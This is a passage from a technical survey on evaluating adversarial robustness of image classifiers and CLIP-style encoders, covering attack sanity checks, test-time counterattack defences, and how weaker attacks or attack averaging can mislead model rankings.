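An attack needs enough steps to converge. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps if each step changes a pixel value by one level out of 255. Attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting accuracy against the number of steps until the curve flattens. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step limit is hard to justify as part of the threat model.

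A flat curve shows only that the search has stopped improving. In the one-dimensional example above, PGD started from the unchanged input ends at the same harmless point whether it runs for ten steps or ten thousand.

One way to test an attack is to increase its radius. A larger radius gives the attack more images to choose from, so accuracy should never rise. It should fall to the level of guessing by a radius of 0.5, where the attack can turn any picture uniform grey, and to zero with no limit. If accuracy levels off well above these values, the attack is missing images that would fool the model.

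**Attacks without gradients** should almost always do worse than attacks that use them. The comparison has to be made image by image. Suppose a gradient attack fools the model on 50 images out of 100 and a gradient-free attack fools it on 40. The averages look normal, but if the gradient attack failed on 20 of those 40 images, it is missing many adversarial examples. A more demanding check uses an attack that sees only the predicted class, not the scores. Such attacks are much slower, but a defence has fewer ways to block them by accident.

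**Restarts.** Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points have worked well in earlier research, but Mosbach and colleagues needed thousands to reduce a clean logit pairing network's accuracy to 4.1%.

For a randomised defence, the tester can also fix the random numbers and attack again. If the attack still fails, randomness is not the cause, and the attack probably contains an error. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and watch how the success rate changes.

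These checks are better at exposing a bad attack than at confirming a good one. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their list. Each pass increases confidence in a high score by ruling out one explanation for it.

Independent retests remain useful for the same reason, but they are rare. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that about one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Missing code is one obstacle. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences for their 2018 study as attacking them.

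### A current case: defending CLIP at test time

*Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents directional orthogonal counterattack (DOC), a defence for CLIP that needs no training, and reports that it is far more robust than FARE. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, DOC kept 69.16% accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255, while a FARE encoder kept 17.72%.

DOC builds on test-time counterattack (TTC), which Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, had introduced shortly before. TTC leaves CLIP's weights alone and alters each incoming image before classifying it. With φ for CLIP's image encoder, it looks for the change that moves the image's embedding as far as possible:

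$$\delta^*(x) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x)\|_2$$

FARE uses nearly the same search to create its training attacks. Here the defender runs it on the received image, hoping to push an attacked image out of the region where the attacker put it.

The search would also damage clean images, so TTC first checks whether an image looks attacked. Xing and colleagues found that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. TTC measures this movement as a share of the embedding's length. If the share is at least 0.2, TTC only adds the noise. Otherwise it runs the counterattack for a few steps.

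DOC adds momentum to the counterattack and varies it with a random direction at right angles to the gradient. It also replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, based on cosine similarity averaged over several noisy copies of the image. Jiang and colleagues write that noise moves attacked images more than clean ones, but their formula, like TTC, applies the strongest counterattack to the images that noise moves least.

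The table shows accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255, as DOC's developers measured it.

| Defence | STL-10, clean | STL-10, attacked | 16 datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 96.41% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| FARE, finetuned at 4/255 | 89.11% | 17.72% | 3.78% |
| TTC | 96.03% | 51.89% | 21.22% |
| DOC | 95.83% | 69.16% | 31.02% |

How to read these figures depends on what the attacker knew. For TTC, Xing and colleagues state that the attacker had CLIP's weights and gradients but no access to the operations at test time. The attacker therefore built the attack against CLIP alone, without accounting for the counterattack that would then alter the image. The DOC paper does not specify whether its attacker knew about the defence. It otherwise follows TTC's setup and describes no attack that differentiates through the counterattack, so its attacker probably didn't know either.

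DOC's own results hint at this. In a comparison of its components, the version equivalent to TTC averaged 21.43% under PGD-10 and 21.97% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack should do more damage than ten steps of PGD if run against the whole defence, since it includes 100 steps of a better version of PGD. The result makes sense if AutoAttack was run only against CLIP, because some of its images may barely cross CLIP's decision boundary, and a small further change can bring them back. Full DOC averaged 31.04% under PGD-10 and 25.89% under AutoAttack, so the headline figure also comes from the weaker attack.

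A simpler defence did just as well under this kind of test. Xing and colleagues averaged CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped versions of each image. On STL-10 under PGD-10 at 1/255, this raised accuracy from 11.0% to 78.5%, compared with 76.7% for TTC and 59.1% for FARE, though the gain varied considerably between runs. The score is high mainly because images built to attack one version of a system easily stop working on another. Cropping and flipping do not make CLIP's features robust, and an attacker who expects them can include them in the search, as the 2018 retests did with random resizing.

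Xing and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They cite a 2022 study which found that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences, and they set out an attack on their own method. The attacker maximises the classification loss after the counterattack instead of before it:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(\phi(x' + \delta^*(x')),\, y\big)$$

Computing $\delta^*$ takes several gradient steps, so they propose approximating it with one step from a random start, which the attacker can differentiate through. They give no results for this attack, and the DOC paper gives none for any adaptive attack.

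One could also build the attack from methods described earlier. The counterattack moves each pixel value by at most 4/255, so BPDA could run the full defence and treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. Averaging over several runs would account for the random starts and DOC's random directions. The attacker could also try to make the image more sensitive to noise, so that the defence takes it for a clean one and holds back its counterattack. If one of these attacks failed, the checks in the previous table would help show whether the defence or the attack was responsible.

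Without such a result, the two papers don't establish how accurate DOC is against an attacker who knows about it. On STL-10, its accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and 69.16%. CLIP's own accuracy under attack is almost zero, so a large drop is plausible, but it isn't certain because the counterattack changes what the attacker has to achieve.

The comparison with FARE is unfair in either case. FARE is a single differentiable encoder, so its 17.72% comes from an attack on the complete defence. The FARE encoder used here is also weak. It was finetuned on Tiny ImageNet rather than the larger ImageNet dataset that Schlarmann and colleagues used. Their encoder of the same size averaged 21.9% over 13 datasets at 4/255 under two of AutoAttack's components, while the Tiny ImageNet encoder averages 3.78% over 16 datasets under PGD-10.

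Some attackers may know only the public CLIP model, not the system that uses it. A fair test of that case would use images built for the original CLIP against both defences. FARE would probably score far above 17.72% on those images, just as Mądry and colleagues' network was much more accurate on images built for an ordinary copy than on images built for itself.

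## Do comparisons of unsupervised losses hold under stronger attacks?

Some published comparisons between training losses hold under a stronger attack. In others, leads of five or six percentage points have shrunk to less than one, and a few have reversed.

A stronger attack lowers every model's measured accuracy, but not always by the same amount. Write $g$ for a model's overestimation gap, its accuracy under the weaker attack minus its accuracy under the stronger one. Model A's lead over model B then changes as follows:

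$$\text{lead under the stronger attack} = \text{lead under the weaker attack} - (g_A - g_B)$$

If the weaker attack overstates the robustness of both models by ten points, it is badly wrong about each model but gives the right margin between them. If it overstates A's robustness by nine points and B's by four, a five-point lead for A disappears. The order changes only when the difference between the two overstatements is larger than the original lead. A smaller difference changes the margin but not the order. A still stronger attack could change the margin again.

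### Web images and the lead of UAT++

In 2019, Uesato and colleagues trained UAT++ networks on the whole labelled CIFAR-10 training set plus unlabelled images from the web. For each class, they added the 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 web images their filtering classifier was most confident about. They compared these networks with a TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues had released, which was trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

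All the networks in the table have the same 34-layer design, and the radius is 8/255. Columns with an asterisk show differences between published figures.

| Training | 20-step FGSM | MultiTargeted | Gap* | Lead over TRADES, FGSM* | Lead over TRADES, MultiTargeted* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.93% | 47.10% | 5.83 | −4.18 | −5.48 |
| TRADES | 57.11% | 52.58% | 4.53 | – | – |
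| UAT++, 100,000 web images | 59.41% | 52.64% | 6.77 | +2.30 | +0.06 |
| UAT++, 200,000 web images | 62.18% | 53.35% | 8.83 | +5.07 | +0.77 |
| UAT++, 500,000 web images | 58.04% | 48.99% | 9.05 | +0.93 | −3.59 |

Under 20-step FGSM, all three UAT++ networks beat TRADES. Under MultiTargeted, the network trained with 100,000 web images matches TRADES, the one with 200,000 is slightly ahead, and the one with 500,000 is clearly behind.

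Chance could explain a lead of 0.77 points. If two networks disagree on 15% of the 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 0.4 points, and differences between training runs would add to it. Data cleaning can have an effect of similar size. In an earlier version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact copies of test images from the web collection, and robust accuracies were roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher than after they also removed near-copies.

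They attribute the poor result with 500,000 images to irrelevant pictures, and clean accuracy was also 7.5 points lower than with 200,000. The weaker attack also showed this problem, with the 500,000-image network 4.1 points behind the 200,000-image one, close to the 4.4 points under MultiTargeted. But it was misleading for the comparison with TRADES, because switching to MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of both UAT++ networks about twice as much as that of the TRADES network.

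A stronger attack can also widen a lead. TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training by 4.2 points under 20-step FGSM and by 5.5 under MultiTargeted.

### How much of the record came from the web images?

Uesato and colleagues' best result, 56.30% under MultiTargeted, came from a 106-layer UAT++ network trained with 200,000 web images. This was 3.72 points higher than the 34-layer TRADES network's result, and in their abstract they attribute an improvement of 4% to the additional unlabelled data.

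The web images seem to supply most of this lead under the weaker attack, but under the stronger one most of it appears only with the deeper network. Under 20-step FGSM, the weaker attack, the 106-layer network leads TRADES by 6.54 points and the 34-layer UAT++ network with the same web images leads it by 5.07, so the extra layers add 1.47. Under MultiTargeted, the stronger attack, the two leads are 3.72 and 0.77 points, so the extra layers add 2.95.

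Depth alone may not have been enough. Uesato and colleagues tried deeper networks because the 34-layer ones could not fit the larger training set, and had low robust accuracy even on their training images. The benefit of extra depth may depend on having the extra images, and vice versa. A 106-layer TRADES network trained without web images would help separate the two effects, but they did not report one.

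The gain in guaranteed accuracy that Carmon and colleagues got with randomised smoothing is better evidence that unlabelled images help, because no stronger attack can remove that gain.

The experiments with few labels are harder to judge because Uesato and colleagues report them only under 20-step FGSM. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, UAT++ beat training on the labelled images alone by 21.6 points. In the table above, no UAT++ lead changed by more than 4.6 points between the two attacks, and a change of similar size would leave most of the 21.6-point gain. But it could remove most of UAT-OT's 6.4-point lead over VAT, or reverse the 1.4-point difference between UAT++ and training with all the labels.

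With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, UAT++ had 50.43% accuracy under 20-step PGD and ACL had 50.01%. That 0.4-point lead is too small to show which method is more robust, and there is no AutoAttack figure for that UAT++ network. Luo and colleagues could not fill this gap when they compared semi-supervised methods, because Uesato and colleagues had not released their training code or a network of the right size.

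### Why the gradient-free check did not help

Uesato and colleagues checked their 106-layer network for gradient masking with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. The table shows the network's accuracy under every attack they tried and under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein later ran on it.

| Attack | How it searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 40 steps with estimated gradients | 64.9% |
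| 20-step FGSM | 20 gradient steps | 63.65% |
| Restarted PGD | 200 steps from 20 starting points, away from the correct class | 61.10% |
| MultiTargeted | 200 steps from 20 starting points, towards each wrong class | 56.30% |
| AutoAttack | four different attacks | 56.03% |

SPSA did less damage than PGD, as expected if the gradients are useful. The two attacks also ended at similar loss values on most images. Yet the robust accuracy measured with PGD was almost five points too high.

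SPSA and PGD minimised the same loss, the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Both therefore tend to move the image towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even when another would be easier to reach. SPSA can show that PGD's gradients are wrong, but it is much less likely to find adversarial examples that PGD misses by following correct gradients, because it follows an estimate of those same gradients.

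Giving PGD more computation did not make it a stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues ran it for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, or 100,000 gradient steps per image. This was slightly weaker than 200 steps from each of 20 starting points, which takes only 4,000. MultiTargeted takes 36,000 steps and lowered accuracy by another 4.8 points, so the gain came from aiming at each class separately.

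They then took four images on which MultiTargeted had succeeded and restarted PGD had failed, and plotted the loss across a slice of the allowed ball. The surface was smooth, without the jagged shape that often accompanies masking. But over a large part of the ball, the loss sloped away from the adversarial example, so most random starts would lead PGD to a harmless point.

Gradient masking did play some part. On randomly chosen images, PGD reached almost the same loss from every starting point. Among the images that only MultiTargeted had broken, they found two on which PGD's final loss varied with the starting point, which they took as evidence of masking on some images. The SPSA test was too coarse to show this, because a network whose gradients are mostly sound can pass it and still have hundreds of adversarial examples that PGD misses.

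### Contrastive encoders under AutoAttack

Fan and colleagues tested AdvCL and competing methods with both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with standard linear finetuning. Columns marked with an asterisk again come from subtraction.

| Pretraining | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gap* | Lead over supervised, PGD-20* | Lead over supervised, AutoAttack* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
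| Supervised adversarial training | 44.40% | 42.22% | 2.18 | – | – |
| RoCL | 39.54% | 28.38% | 11.16 | −4.86 | −13.84 |
| ACL | 42.87% | 39.13% | 3.74 | −1.53 | −3.09 |
| AdvCL | 50.45% | 42.57% | 7.88 | +6.05 | +0.35 |

The order is the same under PGD and AutoAttack, but the margins are very different. AdvCL appears to beat supervised pretraining comfortably under PGD, but under AutoAttack its lead is only 35 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-100, its lead also falls, from 4.26 points to 0.25. RoCL looks a little worse than supervised pretraining under PGD and far worse under AutoAttack.

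Fan and colleagues also tested AdvCL against PGD with larger radii and more steps, and it still outperformed the other methods. These tests all used the same type of attack, so they could not show how well AdvCL would withstand another type.

AdvCL's remaining lead over supervised pretraining also depends on which supervised baseline is used. Luo and colleagues' supervised encoder, with the same finetuning protocol, kept 46.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, four points more than Fan and colleagues' version and 3.7 points more than AdvCL.

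AdvCL's lead over ACL is more durable, falling from 7.6 points under PGD to 3.4 under AutoAttack, which is still too large to be explained by the choice of test images. However, that version of AdvCL used ImageNet clusters. When Luo and colleagues reran it with CIFAR-10 clusters, AdvCL had 37.46% accuracy under AutoAttack and ACL had 37.62%, so the remaining lead may come from the ImageNet data.

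### Where the order changes

When an encoder is transferred to a new dataset, whether ACL or AdvCL appears more robust can depend on the attack. Fan and colleagues pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then used standard linear finetuning on STL-10. With CIFAR-100 pretraining, AdvCL was more accurate than ACL under 20-step PGD (30.35% to 26.32%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (20.86% to 21.75%). AdvCL was also 4.8 points more accurate on clean images, so it may be the better choice when attacks are rare. With CIFAR-10 pretraining, AdvCL's lead shrank from four points under PGD to less than half a point under AutoAttack.

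The ranking of the two methods also reverses after adversarial full finetuning on CIFAR-100, this time in AdvCL's favour. ACL is 0.65 points ahead under PGD but 1.09 behind under AutoAttack. A weak attack therefore doesn't consistently favour one of these losses, and the result can depend on how the encoder is turned into a classifier.

Comparisons between closely related methods have held up better. Luo and colleagues tested ACL and its two descendants, DynACL and DynACL++, with standard linear finetuning on CIFAR-10. DynACL led ACL by 7.96 points under 20-step PGD and 7.42 under AutoAttack, and DynACL++ led ACL by 8.77 and 8.84. The leads may have changed little between attacks because the methods are similar in design, but two comparisons are too few to establish that.

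### Possible causes of the unequal gaps

RoCL's gap is three times as large as ACL's, although both methods train against attacks on a contrastive loss. Three explanations seem plausible, but the published experiments test only one directly.

Standard linear finetuning trains the final layer on clean images, so that layer might rely on features that only a strong attack can change. Adversarial linear finetuning tests this by training the same layer on attacked images.

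Fan and colleagues found that switching to adversarial linear finetuning raised AdvCL's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.45% to 52.01%. Luo and colleagues made the same change with the ImageNet version of AdvCL, and accuracy under AutoAttack went from 42.57% to 42.54%. Together, these results put the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy at about 9.5 points, up from 7.9. The figures come from different papers, but the models were probably very similar, since their clean accuracies after adversarial linear finetuning were 79.39% and 79.41%. Training the final layer on clean images therefore doesn't explain AdvCL's large gap. It may explain a little of ACL's, since adversarial linear finetuning raised ACL's accuracy by 3.3 points under AutoAttack but only 2.5 under PGD.

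Adversarial full finetuning, which updates the whole network on labelled adversarial examples, does even out the gaps. In Fan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it reduced RoCL's gap from 11.2 points to 3.5 and AdvCL's from 7.9 to 3.0, while the supervised network's gap rose from 2.2 to 3.7. Updating only the final layer does not even out the gaps, which suggests that their cause lies in the encoder's features. But full finetuning changes too much at once to identify that cause.

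Very large class scores weaken attacks that use cross-entropy, and some of AutoAttack's components avoid this problem. If RoCL's and AdvCL's classifiers produce larger scores than the others, PGD would overestimate their robustness more. This is a conjecture, since neither Fan and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report the size of the scores or repeat PGD after rescaling them.

The UAT++ results allow a partial test of whether output scale explains the gap between 20-step FGSM and MultiTargeted. Restarted PGD used the difference between class scores instead of cross-entropy, but MultiTargeted still lowered accuracy by 4.8 points more, about two thirds of the total gap. Output scale is therefore unlikely to explain most of it.

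**A mismatch between training and test attacks.** A network might learn to resist the kind of attack used in its training but not other kinds. UAT++ was trained against a ten-step attack that pushes each image away from its assigned class without choosing a target, while MultiTargeted tries every target in turn. AdvCL was trained partly against an attack on cluster labels, which is more like the PGD attack in the test than like AutoAttack. Both have large gaps, as this explanation predicts.

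Other results don't fit this explanation. The supervised encoder's training attack resembles the PGD test even more closely, but the encoder has the smallest gap in the table. When Luo and colleagues added adversarial training on cluster labels to ACL, the gap fell from 2.8 points to 2.2. A mismatch may contribute to some of the gaps, but it doesn't predict which methods will have large ones.

The gap can also vary for the same loss. With supervised pretraining on CIFAR-10, it was 2.2 points when Fan and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and 8.2 points when they trained a new linear classifier for STL-10. A reader therefore can't correct an old PGD figure by subtracting a standard amount for the training method.

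More direct tests would take fairly little compute, since they need no new pretraining. One could rerun PGD after dividing the scores by a constant, or with a loss that ignores their scale. Running AutoAttack's four components separately would show whether targeted searches cause most of the extra errors in RoCL and AdvCL, as they did in UAT++. If Square Attack often succeeded where the gradient attacks had failed, masking would be the more likely explanation.

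### CLIP and the average over several attacks

The same problem can be harder to see when a paper averages the results of several attacks. Xing and colleagues compared AdvFLYP with earlier ways of finetuning CLIP, rerunning those methods from released code and testing every encoder with three attacks. The table gives accuracy over their 14 datasets at a radius of 1/255.

FARE is the only method here that finetunes without labels or captions. PMG-AFT extends TeCoA with a term that keeps the outputs close to those of the original CLIP. TGA-ZSR adds a term that keeps the model's attention on the same parts of the picture. CW-10 is a ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack that uses the difference between class scores instead of cross-entropy. The last column is the average of the three attacks, as calculated by Xing and colleagues.

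| Finetuning | PGD-10 | CW-10 | AutoAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06% | 3.94% | 0.05% | 2.35% |
| FARE | 21.92% | 23.35% | 20.97% | 22.08% |
| TeCoA | 33.77% | 33.04% | 32.17% | 33.00% |
| PMG-AFT | 35.85% | 34.87% | 33.89% | 34.87% |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.93% | 38.24% | 0.07% | 25.41% |
| AdvFLYP | 35.99% | 35.90% | 34.94% | 35.61% |
| AdvFLYP with both extra terms | 39.15% | 38.30% | 37.74% | 38.39% |

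For most of the finetuned encoders, accuracy is only one or two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, and their order stays the same. The small radius may be one reason, because a network's loss is closer to linear over a short distance, so even a simple search does fairly well.

TGA-ZSR is the exception. It ranks second under both PGD-10 and CW-10 but has almost no accuracy under AutoAttack. On STL-10, its accuracy falls from 78.89% under PGD-10 to 0.11% under AutoAttack. Although PGD-10 and CW-10 use different losses, neither exposed this weakness.

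Against an attacker who chooses the most damaging attack, TGA-ZSR keeps at most 0.07% accuracy and FARE at most 20.97%. Averaging over the attacks hides this failure and makes TGA-ZSR appear somewhat more robust than FARE, at 25.41% compared with 22.08%. The average depends on which attacks the testers include and doesn't describe any one of them. Adding another weak attack would raise it and adding another strong one would lower it, with no change to the model.

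TGA-ZSR's extra term applies during training, so no obvious component blocks the gradient at test time. The sudden collapse may mean that the network learned to mask its gradients, or that the reimplementation or the test contains an error. The AutoAttack figure combines four attacks, so running each one separately would show which of them succeeded. It would also help to check that the altered images stay within 1/255 of the originals.

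Averaging over attacks can also determine which of two closely matched methods ranks higher. At a radius of 4/255, four times the radius used in finetuning, AdvFLYP with both extra terms is ahead of plain AdvFLYP by 0.27 points under PGD and 0.09 under CW, but behind by 0.17 under AutoAttack. Its average over the three attacks is higher, at 5.93% against 5.87%, but none of these differences is large enough to rank the two versions. The result is much clearer at 1/255, where the extra terms add 2.8 points even under AutoAttack.

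PGD also overestimates robust accuracy by a larger proportion at the larger radius. At 1/255, TeCoA's accuracy falls from 33.77% under PGD to 32.17% under AutoAttack, a relative drop of about 5%. At 4/255, it falls from 4.40% to 2.49%, a relative drop of 43%.

TeCoA's lead over FARE changes little with the attack: 11.9 points under PGD-10, 9.7 under CW-10 and 11.2 under AutoAttack. The choice of test attack therefore doesn't explain why Schlarmann and colleagues found the two methods almost equal at this radius. Their longer training attack might explain it, so finetuning FARE again with a ten-step PGD attack would be more informative than testing the existing encoder with another attack.

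## Can a cheap or label-free test still rank models?

A quick test can rule out a fragile model, but it is much less reliable for ranking models and can't establish how robust any of them is. AutoAttack can take hours on a large network, and measuring robust accuracy requires labelled test images, so researchers have tried to compare models with a few gradient steps, without labels, or without any attack.

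### Three uses of a test

People test robustness to estimate a model's robust accuracy, rank several models, or discard weak ones before using more computation on the rest. How much a test that takes little computation helps with each purpose depends on the difference between what an attack's success shows and what its failure shows.

When an attack finds a misclassified image inside the allowed ball, that image is an adversarial example, however crude the attack. Anyone can confirm it by measuring the change and running the classifier once. A failed attack doesn't show that no adversarial example exists, because it may have missed one. If a single gradient step fools a network on 70 of 100 images, the network's robust accuracy on those 100 images is at most 30%. It could be lower, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of the other 30.

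A single attack can be enough to reject a model, because running more attacks can only lower the measured robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network, by Chan and colleagues, had a published robust accuracy of 15.5%. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, one 100-step run of APGD with cross-entropy lowered that to 2.06% at ε = 8/255. A user who needs 40% robust accuracy could reject the network without running the rest of AutoAttack. But a tester who had run only Square Attack would have measured 71.43%.

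A quick attack alone isn't enough to rank models. If it leaves model A with 60% accuracy and model B with 45%, either could be the more robust, because the attack may have missed more adversarial examples on A. Several of the rankings above changed under AutoAttack for this reason.

### Attacking an encoder without labels

An encoder outputs embeddings rather than classes, so testing its robustness usually requires adding a classifier and labelled images. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) proposes measuring the embeddings directly. Its attacker, like Lei and colleagues', knows only the public encoder. If the attacker can alter a cat photograph so that its embedding nearly matches that of a dog photograph, a private classifier built on the encoder will probably label the altered photograph a dog.

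With $f$ for the encoder and $d$ for the distance between two embeddings, their untargeted attack moves an image's embedding as far as possible from where it started, and their targeted attack moves it towards the embedding of another image $x_j$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_j)\big)$$

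PGD searches for both, with the distance in place of a classification loss. FARE's training attack is nearly the same as the untargeted one.

A distance of 5 might be large for one encoder and small for another, so the measures compare it with distances between unmodified images.

| Measure | Attack | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Universal quantile | untargeted | share of clean image pairs that lie closer together than the attacked image and its original |
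| Breakaway risk | untargeted | chance that the attacked image lies closer to a random other image than to its original |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | untargeted | share of attacked images whose nearest clean image is still their original |
| Relative quantile | targeted | distance to the target image after the attack, divided by the distance before |
| Overlap risk | targeted, both ways | share of pairs in which attacked image B lies closer to clean image A than attacked image A does |
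| Adversarial margin | targeted, both ways | difference between those two distances, divided by the distance between the clean images; negative if they overlap |

Even a small breakaway risk can matter a lot. At a risk of 0.25%, an attacked image in a collection of a million would, on average, be closer to about 2,500 other images than to its own original.

### What the label-free measures found

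Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied the measures to six public encoders based on ResNet-50 that other groups had trained without labels or attacks. No encoder was best on every measure. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk, 34.3%, but the highest breakaway risk, 0.414%. SimCLR had the lowest breakaway risk, 0.039%, with an overlap risk of 45.6%.

The ranking also depended on the number of attack steps. At ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, five untargeted steps gave a median universal quantile of 14% for the PixPro encoder and 81% for AMDIM. After 50 steps, the median was 99.9% for all six encoders. PixPro's apparent advantage disappeared, though values so close to the maximum could hide remaining differences.

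Even the 50-step attack was probably weak. Each step moved a pixel value by 0.001, so 50 steps could move it at most 0.05 from its random starting point, but the far edge of the ball could be almost 0.1 away. Doubling the radius to 0.10 made the 50-step targeted attack slightly less successful on all six encoders, which suggests the search was incomplete.

They then trained one of the encoders, MoCo v2, for ten more epochs on unlabelled ImageNet pictures and adversarial copies of them. They trained three versions, one with the targeted attack, one with the untargeted attack, and one with an attack on MoCo's contrastive loss. The last two rows of the table give the success rate of impersonation against a linear classifier that the attack did not use. Impersonation alters a cat photograph to give it a dog's embedding, or the reverse.

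| Measure | MoCo v2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean ImageNet accuracy, linear classifier | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 34.2% | 18.9% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| Impersonation, 50 steps | 76.4% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 71.9% |

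Adversarial training greatly changed the encoder according to the label-free measures. It also halved the success rate of three-step impersonation, but 50-step impersonation succeeded almost as often as before. The overlap risk of zero comes from only a ten-step attack, which could change a pixel value by at most a fifth of the radius. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that the 50-step attacks on the trained encoders distort the pictures in ways a person could notice.

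The results for MoCo v3, which uses a transformer, are a clearer warning. The same training cut its overlap risk from 62.8% to below 10%, but the success rate of 50-step impersonation rose from 90.2% to about 95%. Breakaway risk also rose. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest the learning rate may have been too low.

Overlap risk also failed to predict impersonation among the six original encoders. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk but the highest 50-step impersonation rate, 91.0%. MoCo v2 had an overlap risk of 91.8% and the lowest impersonation rate. This evidence comes from a single two-class task, but impersonation is the threat the measures were meant to capture. Petrov and Kwiatkowska themselves call for measures that predict it better.

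### Structural Gradient Alignment

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, leave out the attack altogether. Their score, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), relies on an observation about adversarially trained networks. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels tends to follow the outlines of the picture in a robust network, while in a fragile one it looks more like scattered noise. The calculation for each unlabelled image has five steps:

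1. Run the model and treat its own answer as the correct one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that answer with respect to every pixel value, once.
3. Keep only the signs of the gradient, optionally setting its smallest entries to zero, and turn the result into a greyscale picture.
4. Smooth this picture and a greyscale copy of the original image in the same way, then mark the strongest edges in each. This gives two maps of ones and zeros.
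5. Measure how similar the two maps are.

One of the similarity measures is the Dice score. For edge maps $A$ and $B$, it is essentially

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If each map marks 500 pixels and they have 200 in common, the score is 400/1,000, or 0.4. A model's SGA score is the average of these scores over the images, usually ten.

The method's settings, such as the smoothing and the edge threshold, can be combined in 4,608 ways. Without calibration, the method uses the combination that spreads the models' scores furthest apart. Calibration instead selects the combination that best reproduces a known ranking of other models in the group.

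Wang and colleagues tested 38 models in four groups and compared the SGA rankings with rankings by accuracy under 50-step PGD. Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, so a random order would average 50%. The table gives agreement without calibration, using ten photographs of faces or of places. One undefended classifier belongs to two groups.

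| Group | Models | Pairs | Faces | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, L2 attack | 13 | 78 | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| Image classifiers, L-infinity attack | 14 | 91 | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| CLIP encoders | 7 | 21 | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| LLaVA with different CLIP encoders | 5 | 10 | 76.2% | 69.9% |

SGA averages 83.72% across the eight results, so it puts about one pair in six in the wrong order. Calibration raises the average only to 85.36%, even though it uses the correct order of all but one model in the group.

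SGA ranked the 14 classifiers in 18 seconds on one graphics card, using only ten images. AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test a single large network on 1,000 images. At that rate, it would need about three minutes for ten.

### What the agreement figures hide

The average depends heavily on which models are in each group. Twelve of the 13 classifiers in the L2 group come from one earlier study, which trained each of three network designs at four radii. Their accuracy under PGD ranges from 4% to 75%, which makes many of the pairs easy to rank.

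The CLIP groups include FARE and TeCoA encoders, so they are closer to the choices that users of label-free training face. In the LLaVA group, four of the ten pairs include the undefended encoder. If SGA always ranked that encoder last, it ordered only 50% to 60% of the other six pairs correctly, hardly better than chance. Otherwise, it sometimes failed to rank the undefended encoder below a defended one.

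One large error shows the risk of using SGA to discard models. PGD ranked a large TeCoA encoder first among the seven CLIP encoders, with 30.4% accuracy at 8/255, but SGA usually ranked it fifth, so a tester who kept only SGA's top four would usually have discarded it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods may capture different aspects of robustness. However, three of the seven encoders had 8.4% accuracy or less under PGD, and only two encoders can rank below fifth place, so SGA ranked at least one of those three above the TeCoA encoder. Each successful PGD attack proves that the model fails on that input, so that weaker encoder's true robust accuracy is at most 8.4%. SGA's order can be right only if a stronger attack would lower the TeCoA encoder's accuracy from 30.4% to 8.4% or less.

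Another problem is that the reference rankings come from attacks, and agreement with an attack can't reveal its mistakes. For the L-infinity classifiers, Wang and colleagues also compared SGA with AutoAttack's ranking and found similar agreement. But PGD and AutoAttack ranked 96.7% of those pairs the same way, and both rely mostly on gradients. If both overestimated the same model's robustness, a score with the same error would count as correct.

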